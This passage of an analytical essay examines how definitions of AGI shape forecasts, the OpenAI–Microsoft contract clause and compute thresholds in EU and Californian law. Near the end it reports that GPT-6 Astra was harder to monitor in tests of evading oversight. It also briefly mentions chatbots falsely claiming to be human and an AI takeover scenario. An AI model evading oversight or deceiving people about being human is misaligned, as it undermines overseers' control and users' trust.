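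Adoption is also a lagging indicator, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, who note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. A government that waited for Kwon's ratio to fall before preparing for AGI might start years after the first AGI appeared. The ratio was also weak evidence about GPT-4, which had been available for only a year when Kwon wrote. Even a model that could do every office job in the country would probably still have had a high ratio by then. GPT-4o's results are better evidence, since it usually lost to the professionals and using it took them more time than it saved.

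An alternative is to measure the capability share, as Nilsson recommended. This removes the delay and the effects of law and habit, but it requires finding out what AI could do if people let it. In practice that means benchmarks with tidy instructions, hired judges and sometimes a mock bathroom, which are much easier to game than a labour market. A test based on use is hard to fake because employers have time to find the failures, but it detects AGI late because finding them takes time.

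A compromise would be to hire AI on trial. Researchers could draw vacancies at random from the whole economy and give an AI system each job for three months, with the manager and customers that a new employee would have. The manager would then say whether she wanted to keep it at a stated price. Some jobs would need special legal permission, and a person might have to sign the papers, as in Suleyman's test. The trial would cost much more than a benchmark, but it is difficult to fool a manager for three months, and nobody would have to wait decades for the technology to spread. Repeating the trial with each year's vacancies would keep the set of jobs current.

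## How the definition moves the forecast date

AGI forecasts made in 2026 ranged from the following year to the next century, while some people said AGI had already arrived. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, but much of the spread is because they define AGI differently.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several kinds of definition, and only those based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on learning efficiency, the structure of human abilities or a list of required capacities did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without data on how much labour AI had replaced. The forecast date for AGI therefore also depends on which definition the forecaster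 uses.

### What a forecast needs

On 8 October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, with nine predictions for the next twelve months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), asks how anyone will grade it. Benaich grades his own predictions, which few people do. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His rule is that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so the rule doesn't help.

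A forecasting question needs three things that a slogan lacks:

- **Resolution criteria**, which state what has to happen for the answer to be yes.
- **A judge**, who decides the cases that the criteria don't clearly cover.
- **A date**, meaning either a deadline or a rule for which day counts as the day it happened.

Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. The answer was no, and it was easy to check. But the question was only about an announcement, and even announcements can be unclear. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has arrived but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. If Metaculus had asked the same question about Astra, someone would have had to decide whether Brockman's personal belief counted as a claim by the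 company.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. A user called Anthony (2020) opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. The harder one is about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to meet four criteria. The table compares these criteria with what GPT-4 and later systems have done.

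| Criterion | GPT-4 | Later systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakly general AI** | | |
| Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | no | disputed |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | narrowly missed | probably |
| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages | had the score, but at first not the public image input | yes |
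| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | no | no known demonstration |
| **First general AI system** | | |
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | no | no known demonstration |
| Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body | no | no known demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on a large set of academic questions (MMLU) | narrowly missed | yes |
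| Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems in the programming benchmark APPS at the first attempt | almost certainly not | probably |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out that "it" is the trophy. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set of these and 86.4% on MMLU, a few points below both thresholds. It also scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016. The APPS entry is inferred from HumanEval, an easier programming test. GPT-4 solved only 67% of the HumanEval problems, so it would be very unlikely to solve 90% of those in APPS.

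The easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, originally defined "an artificial general intelligence" by four tests that, according to its author, a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Metaculus later changed the name to "weakly general AI" but kept nearly all the same tests. The new name is a fair example for anyone who complains that critics moved the goalposts, though forecasts made before the change are still about the same tests.

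The original text also required the system to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. The 2026 version drops this condition, which outsiders could hardly have checked for a model trained on much of the web. The harder question has changed as well. An older copy of it on the betting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required a score of at least 75% in every MMLU subject.

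### Why the easier question is still open

According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in February 2026 that AI had met three of the four weaker criteria and that only the Atari game was left. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with the Turing test. This count is too generous, because Metaculus requires a single system to meet all four criteria, so three models that each pass one test don't qualify. GPT-3 also seems unlikely to have passed the 90% threshold for the Winograd schemas, since the much stronger GPT-4 missed it.

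The Turing test is the most doubtful of the three. GPT-4.5 passed a version with five-minute conversations, as IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes, but Metaculus's administrators read the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who are trying to catch the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four, because it is the only one with an opponent. Commercial chatbots are also badly suited to the test. Their makers have usually trained them to admit that they're AIs and to refuse certain requests, so a judge who knows this can quickly identify them. A company that wanted its chatbot to pass would probably have to build a version that falsely claims to be human.

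The Loebner Prize itself can't settle the AGI question because its organizers last held the contest in 2019. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, resolved as "ambiguous". The AGI question can still be resolved because it requires only a test *of that type*, which leaves more to the judge's discretion.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement may still be unmet mainly because nobody has bothered to try, since a laboratory would gain little by meeting it. Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, which suggests that it could also learn this 1984 Atari game, although the game is much longer and needs good timing.

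The question closes when somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it does. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question resolves to the day the system and its abilities were first publicly described. OpenAI could therefore close the question by making such a statement in a press release, but Brockman's remark that "we're there" doesn't count because he didn't say that Astra could do the four things the criteria require.

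### What the medians measure

A median forecast is the date by which forecasters collectively give an event a 50% chance of having happened. In early 2020 the median for the easier question was 2050. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that it had fallen to October 2042 and then, about a year later, to January 2026. According to Metaculus, the median had moved later again by the end of August 2025, to April 2027, and two months after that it was October 2027. January 2026 has since passed, and a copy of the site's question list from July 2026 put the median at August 2028.

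Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even though the models got much better. This is probably because forecasters had noticed that strong models kept appearing and nobody ran the tests, rather than because they had become pessimistic about AI. The median is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run the tests.

The newest median forecasts are earlier again. In a copy dated 26 October 2026, Metaculus gives 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for the first general AI system, down from October 2032 in the July copy. The forecasters are still very unsure. For the first general AI system, which is the harder question, the middle half of their probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036.

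In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will appear 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for the first general AI system. This order is odd because the general AI system must be able to assemble a model car, which a superintelligence should also be able to do. Part of the explanation is that medians of uncertain quantities can't simply be added, and that only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the harder AGI question. Some forecasters may also expect superintelligent software to exist before robotic hardware is good enough for the assembly task, in which case "first general AI" is a poor name for what they are forecasting.

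### Every task or every job

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI. In 2023, it asked them about two milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116.

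The researchers put full automation of occupations 69 years later than the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply. But an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and full automation should come at the same time or earlier. Both questions were about what machines could do, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap, though respondents may have unknowingly estimated how much work machines would do instead of how much they could do.

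The order of the questions probably contributed. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to consider particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and then name one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a good kindergarten teacher or a bishop will be slower to say that machines can do every job. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring a particular worker to mind, and a computer scientist may well think first of tasks that look like benchmarks.

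Another, more charitable explanation is that respondents see a job as more than a list of tasks. Much of the Writely engineer's work, for example, was finding out what the task was. A respondent who thinks of jobs this way could consistently expect machines to do every listed task decades before they can do every job. But 69 years is a long gap, and it seems unlikely that many respondents had worked out such a view.

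AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, in which the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. The five-year difference from the earlier survey, which used the same wording, reflects some change in researchers' expectations, but it is small compared with the 69-year difference that came from changing the wording. The tclaim that "AI researchers expect AGI in the 2040s" is therefore incomplete without the question they were answering.

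### A demanding definition and a narrow one

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter standard than Metaculus. As Lee summarizes it, an AGI has to surpass the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. When the institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events.

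Those dates assume that most of the panel's members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80%. As a rough guide, combining that with the median date of 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. The date at which AGI becomes more likely than not would then be later than 2050.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts separate milestones, including an "automated coder" and a superintelligence that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the definition in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the automated coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.

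The group's definition of "full automation of coding" is easier to meet than the name suggests, because an AI could meet it while people still contribute most of the value. Suppose a company's engineers could produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI could produce 110 without engineers, and together they produce 300. The AI qualifies because the company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but losing the engineers would still cut output from 300 units to 110.

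In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expected an automated coder in 2028. The group based its original estimates on METR's time horizons, and its later update moved its dates slightly earlier. Its forecasts also depend on how it models AI's effect on AI research. In December 2025 a new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected a smaller speed-up from AI before then.

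### The forecasts side by side

| What is to arrive | Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI", undefined | Benaich | October 2026 | 2027 (his prediction, not a median) |
| Weakly general AI: four tests | Metaculus | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Automated coder: worth more to the leading company than its engineers | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | 2028 |
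| First general AI system: four harder tests, including a robot | Metaculus | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, AI Impacts | published September 2026 | 2042 |
| The same | AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI that surpasses the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work at limited cost | superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
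| The same | experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, AI Impacts | 2023 | 2116 |

Experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel answered the same question, and their dates were only three years apart. Different questions put to the same kind of people produced dates three years apart on Metaculus and 69 years apart in the AI Impacts survey. On this evidence, the definition can matter at least as much as the choice of forecaster.

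Differences in definition don't fully explain the differences in forecast dates. Metaculus's harder question has a median about twenty years earlier than the institute's, even though it requires a robot and the institute's definition doesn't. Metaculus's academic questions and programming puzzles are a lower bar than the work of top professionals, but its forecasters may also expect faster progress than other people do.

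Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and Todd says he underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but not a strong one, since people can underestimate the next 18 months of progress and still be right that the last few professions will take decades.

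### Defining AI by what it does to the world

Some forecasters prefer to predict when AI will change the world, rather than when it will be intelligent enough to count as AGI. They usually call this *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't require a humanlike mind, or even a single general system, because a collection of narrow systems could have the same effect. Forecasters who use it can avoid the arguments about memory, bodies and reference groups. Their forecasts also directly address what most governments and citizens want to know.

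The definition still needs resolution criteria. One could use economic growth, but a contributor to the discussion of *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a forecast by a group of successful forecasters, prefers Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question about the first year in which world energy consumption will exceed 130% of that in every earlier year. Energy use normally grows by a few per cent a year at most, so a jump of 30% over the previous record would be unmistakable. If AI overpowered humanity and took the world's resources, measured GDP might collapse, but energy use would still rise sharply. The contributor adds that the gap between someone's forecasts for growth and for energy might reveal how likely they think such a takeover is.

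People who forecast AGI don't necessarily expect anything so drastic. Metaculus also asks about average world economic growth five years after AGI, and the median forecast is about 7% a year, more than double the recent rate but far below 30%. Only 35 people had answered, so the number deserves little weight. The forecasts still show that someone can expect AGI soon and a transformed world much later, or never.

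As with Kwon's ratio, the main objection is that the result depends on how society responds. If two countries had identical AI systems but only one allowed new power stations and automated factories, only that country would have transformative AI. A forecast of 2045 might mean that the technology will take until 2045, or that it will be ready in 2030 but permit delays will hold up its use for 15 years. The two cases call for different preparations. The forecast could also turn out wrong because governments were alarmed by it and held AI back.

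Someone who mainly wants to know when life will change can accept all this, because permits do affect that. It's a more serious problem for an engineer who wants to know what will be technically possible, and for a regulator, who can't treat the response to AI as a fixed part of the forecast when she has to decide that response.

Narrow milestones such as the automated coder mostly avoid this problem, but they may not answer the question people care about. A nurse who asks when AI will be able to do her job learns little from a date for automated coding or for reaching the 24th room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Metaculus tries to address this by requiring a unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, on the theory that one system which passes such different tests will be good at much else. That was a sensible guess in 2020, but GPT-4's exam results have since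 shown how unreliable such guesses are.

The AI Futures Project has a better reply. It chose coding because, if AI can take over the programming in AI research, that research may speed up and the other milestones may follow quickly. Its forecast is relevant to the nurse if that reasoning holds. She can also question a specific step, such as whether faster programming would help much when computing power limits experiments, which she can't do with a bare forecast of "AGI 2027".

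### GPT-4 in 2023 and AGI in 2050

The researcher Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does as well as a typical well-educated teenager, or much better, on almost any short intellectual task. He adds that any speculation about when AGI will arrive has to be relative to a particular definition. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel who says 2050 gives a date 27 years later than his, but the two might not disagree about anything. Both could accept that GPT-4 matched a well-educated teenager on short tasks and that AI will not surpass the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work until 2050.

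If they do disagree, it will be about something more specific. He may think amnesia is a defect engineers will fix within a few years, while she thinks fixing it will take a new invention. They may differ on whether an automated coder would speed up research a little or a lot, or on how long it will take to automate the hardest tenth of professional work. Like Nesov and Demski, they may also differ on which threshold should be called AGI, which no forecast can settle.

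They could find out by each giving a probability for every row of the table. If their numbers matched, they would only have been arguing about what a word means. If hers were much lower for the automated coder in 2028, they would disagree about what will happen, and they could learn who was right well before 2050.

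## AGI as a trigger in contracts, and what laws use instead

From 2019 until 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI had money and legal rights that depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. A disagreement over the definition therefore mattered more to them than to two forecasters, who can use different definitions for years with little consequence.

### From "pre-AGI technologies" to $100 billion

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing but didn't want to change its focus by building a product. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. This suited OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit, because Microsoft could sell technologies developed on the way to AGI while OpenAI kept AGI itself free of commercial obligations. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the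 arrangement through OpenAI's later announcements.

OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when a system was AGI. According to AI Productivity, that decision would void Microsoft's commercial licence. OpenAI's web page about its structure described a narrower effect, in which the licence excluded the AGI system but still covered earlier technology. In either case, a board on which Microsoft had no vote could end its rights to what might be OpenAI's most valuable technology.

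The Charter's definition gave Microsoft little protection, because a board could interpret "highly" and "most" in almost any way. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a more concrete test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes a December 2024 report of this by The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had given to investors.

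The profit threshold makes much more sense in a contract than as a definition of AGI. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, so the clause let Microsoft keep its licence until OpenAI was able to pay those investors in full. As a definition, though, it could include a narrow program that placed advertisements extremely well, and it might exclude a system that outperformed people at every job if competition drove the system's price down to its running cost. The wording is also open to dispute because it refers to the ability to generate profits rather than profits already made, so somebody would have to forecast a new model's earnings.

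GPT-4 was far below this threshold, and OpenAI was losing money when Musk sued. If The Information was right, the agreement in force at the time already defined AGI in a way that GPT-4 clearly did not meet, regardless of what Microsoft's researchers had written about "sparks" of AGI.

### The expert panel, and the changes of 2026

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft, under which an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. TechRadar considered this one of the most important changes in the contract, since OpenAI could no longer decide the matter alone.

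Nobody outside the companies could tell how the panel would decide, though, because the companies hadn't said who would be on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they didn't share a definition. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, as The Decoder also reports, and Nadella had objected in February to companies claiming an AGI milestone for themselves.

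On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, the two companies issued a joint statement to reassure people that nothing had changed between them. They said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), but they didn't disclose the definition.

Exactly two months later they amended the agreement. The table compares the effects that a verified declaration of AGI would have had under the October terms with what OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April:

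| Right or payment | If the panel had verified AGI (October 2025 terms) | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | continues through 2032, even for models built after AGI, but no longer exclusive | continues through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host access to the models for developers | ends | gone, since OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
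| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | end | continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | end (in 2030 at the latest) | not mentioned |
| Limits on the computing Microsoft may use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | apparently lapse once OpenAI declares AGI | not mentioned |

OpenAI's April announcement doesn't contain the word AGI. Willison infers that the AGI clause is no longer in effect from the wording that the revenue share continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and The Decoder also reports that the clause is gone. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes Brockman as saying in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

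The companies' statements show that a declaration of AGI no longer affects Microsoft's licence to models and products, OpenAI's choice of cloud provider or the revenue share. They don't show whether the terms in the last two rows still apply. If they do, a verified declaration could end Microsoft's access to the research methods before 2030. Brockman's remark suggests that the companies removed these terms too, but he was answering a reporter's question, and the companies have published only summaries of the agreement.

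Microsoft and OpenAI may have changed their agreement once more. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported on 28 July that the companies had revised their partnership "again" and that Microsoft was giving up exclusive access to the models. Microsoft had already given that up in April, so this may be a late account of the April amendment.

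### What a ruling on GPT-4 would have changed

If OpenAI's board had accepted Musk's argument in March 2024, Microsoft would have had to remove GPT-4 from its Bing search engine and Office software or negotiate for it again, under the licence he relied on. The public would not have gained anything directly, because the licence governed only what Microsoft could do with the technology. To make OpenAI publish GPT-4's design, Musk would still have had to prove his separate claim about the Founding Agreement. If a judge rather than the board had accepted his argument, the effect on Microsoft would have been less clear, because Microsoft wasn't a defendant in that first suit.

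The effect would also have depended on the year. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have kept GPT-4 but lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Under the April 2026 terms, it would have kept the licence and the payments.

The revenue share shows why it matters who decides whether AGI has been reached. Suppose OpenAI took in $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it (both figures are invented). A verified declaration under the October terms would have saved OpenAI $10 billion a year at Microsoft's expense, so neither company could have been an impartial judge.

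Since April, Brockman has been able to call Astra AGI without starting a dispute over payments. The 129 days between the amendment and his welcome to the "AGI era", which Tech Trenches emphasizes, are weak evidence that one led to the other, since OpenAI also had a much stronger model by then. Tech Trenches' better criticism is that OpenAI published many of Astra's scores at launch but none on GDPval, which comes closer than OpenAI's other tests to measuring AGI as the Charter defines it.

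### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions.

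This promise depends on the definition of AGI and on OpenAI's own judgement. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast put "weakly general AI" less than a year away and the "first general AI system" four years away. Someone using the easier definition could think that at least one project already had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though probably none did under the harder one. OpenAI would also have to agree that a rival was safety-conscious, and rivals rarely say that about each other.

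If Brockman is right about Astra, the promise no longer applies. It covers only a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, and no other project can do that if OpenAI already has AGI.

OpenAI hasn't clearly withdrawn the promise, but it no longer repeats it. The five principles that Altman (2026) set out in *Our principles* on 26 April don't include it. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. However, Altman didn't say that the new principles replace the Charter, and Tech Trenches found the Charter's definition of AGI still in place after the Astra launch. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, which makes his silence about the promise harder to excuse.

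Altman offers a weaker commitment. He expects periods in which OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it continues its own work. This has the advantage of not depending on a rival being ahead. But no specified event triggers it, and it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing.

One reasonable argument for dropping the old promise is that if the two leading projects joined forces, even fewer people would control the technology. Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution is for no one to have the ring. But sharing the technology widely would not by itself slow the race that worried OpenAI in 2018. A company that wanted to keep the promise could also have made it more precise, for example by letting outsiders decide when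 the condition was met.

### What the laws count

Legislators have mostly avoided these problems by leaving AGI out of their rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a simple indicator: the developer used more than $10^{23}$ operations (additions or multiplications) to train the model, and it can produce language, images or video. GPT-4 is plainly a general-purpose model in this sense, so European law treats it as general whether or not it is intelligent. When Demski called GPT-4 AGI, he meant little more than that it is general.

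The developers of all such models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold, for example because a great many businesses use it.

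California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report on such a model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments in 2026, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on thresholds rather than a finding that a model is AGI.

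OpenAI has never said how much computing GPT-4 took, so one has to use an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, puts it at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations. The estimate relies on leaked details, according to which OpenAI ran about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their top speed. The top speed of an A100 is $3.12\times10^{14}$ operations per second, and 95 days is about $8.2\times10^{6}$ seconds, so

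$$25{,}000\times(3.12\times10^{14})\times0.34\times(8.2\times10^{6})\approx2\times10^{25}$$

GPT-4's estimated training compute is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one, so it is presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California. The estimate is rough, but both results are fairly safe. The true figure would have to be less than half the estimate to change the European result, and about five times the estimate to change the Californian one. The European duties would have come late for GPT-4, since they began in August 2025 and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

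The answers differ because the thresholds had different purposes. EU negotiators settled on $10^{25}$ in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, to include the strongest models of the day. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used $10^{26}$, which was meant for models that didn't yet exist. Neither threshold was meant to determine whether GPT-4 was as intelligent as a person.

GPT-6 Astra very probably exceeds both thresholds. Axios reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for its largest training run. If each chip could perform $10^{15}$ operations per second and ran at a third of that speed, 100,000 chips would pass $10^{26}$ operations in about five weeks.

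The thresholds determine which developers have to test, publish and report, but developers can still release a model without a regulator's approval. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review of Astra was voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers also write their own safety frameworks, which depend on particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes levels of ability in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI tests its models against these levels and ties safeguards to them.

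Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios describes that level as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing when it determined that Astra could reach this level. It then limited access to the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

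The cyber rating determined who could use what, and OpenAI could apply it without deciding whether Astra was generally intelligent. Brockman's remarks about AGI in the same week had no such effect.

OpenAI is no more impartial in judging whether a model meets its framework's thresholds than the judges of AGI are. It writes the framework, runs or commissions the tests, interprets the results and can change the rules. A specific threshold is still an improvement, because an outside expert can repeat a test of whether a model breaks into a given system, but not a test of whether it is a "spiritual concept".

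On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, which also argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit again raises the questions of which people and which tasks to use for the comparison.

### What a threshold misses

Compute thresholds are much easier to apply than tests of ability, whose results have to be interpreted. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against chips and electricity bills.

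But computing is only a rough proxy for ability, and a worse one over time as developers learn to do more with less. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on most standard benchmarks with about a sixth of the training computing, and it falls below the European threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. A common rule of thumb estimates training computing as six times the number of parameters used for each token times the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives $6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})$, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations.

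The threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch had counted more than 30 above $10^{25}$ by June 2025, so a threshold that once applied only to the leading model soon applied to many that were no longer near the front. It also leaves out the computing a model does when it is used. OpenAI's o3 solved more of Chollet's grid puzzles when it could use more computing on each, and none of that counts as training. Legislators can update the numbers, and the Commission can amend the European one, but the changes will usually come late.

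Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, but they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list, and usually one at a time. An attack might require a system to find a weakness in some software, trick an employee and then stay hidden for a month. If these stages are independent, a model that manages each one 70% of the time completes the attack in about 34% of attempts. Another model that finds the weakness every time but can't do the other two stages never completes it. A threshold for finding software weaknesses might catch only the second model, even though only the first can complete the attack.

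According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than before in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A model that is good at hacking is more worrying if it is also hard to monitor, and a cyber score alone doesn't measure how hard it is to monitor.

The best argument for a general label like AGI is that it covers the breadth people worry about, including combinations of abilities that nobody has listed. But the label doesn't tell a regulator when to act. It seems better to write thresholds for the combinations that matter, such as the ability to carry out a long attack from beginning to end, and to let regulators designate a model that meets no single threshold but is dangerous as a whole. The Commission can already designate models below its compute threshold, which works a little like this.

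### Auditing a definition

Some people and governments will keep using the term "AGI", and they may want to know whose definition they are adopting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint of June 2026, proposes a procedure for finding out. The procedure scores a definition on five criteria for how well it would serve as a public standard, then audits who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify that, and who may revise it.

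Its author argues that a definition isn't false just because a company profits from it, but that it deserves the same suspicion as a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The questions are easy to apply to the standards already described:

| Question | $100 billion in profits (2023, as reported) | Expert panel (2025) | EU compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft | EU legislators |
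| Who gains from a verdict? | both companies have money at stake | both companies have money at stake | developers gain if their model falls below it |
| Who certifies? | not publicly known | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | the developer notifies the Commission |
| Can outsiders check? | no | only an unnamed panel | the Commission can demand information and test the model |
| Who may revise it? | the two companies | the two companies, who amended the deal within six months | the Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |

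The comparison doesn't show that $10^{25}$ is a good threshold. A definition can be well governed and still measure the wrong thing, so the audit also needs the five criteria.

The preprint's larger concern is countries that import both AI systems and the vocabulary for them. It uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean a country's ability to contest, certify and revise a definition of AGI under public accountability. For example, a ministry that buys a system advertised as AGI should be able to define the term itself and reject the seller's definition.

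So far this framework is untested and the work of one person, who chose the definitions, scored them and carried out the demonstration. The author acknowledges that other people need to apply the procedure and see whether they get similar scores. If two careful auditors disagreed widely, the scores would be of little use, though the questions would still be worth asking. The author also concedes that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the AGI label. The audit is therefore most useful where a rule or contract depends on the term, and the best-known contract that did so apparently no longer does.

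### Dropping AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the word creates an illusion of consensus, in which people believe they are working towards the same thing when they aren't. Altman and Nadella are a good example, since they had a contractual definition of AGI but no shared idea of what it was.

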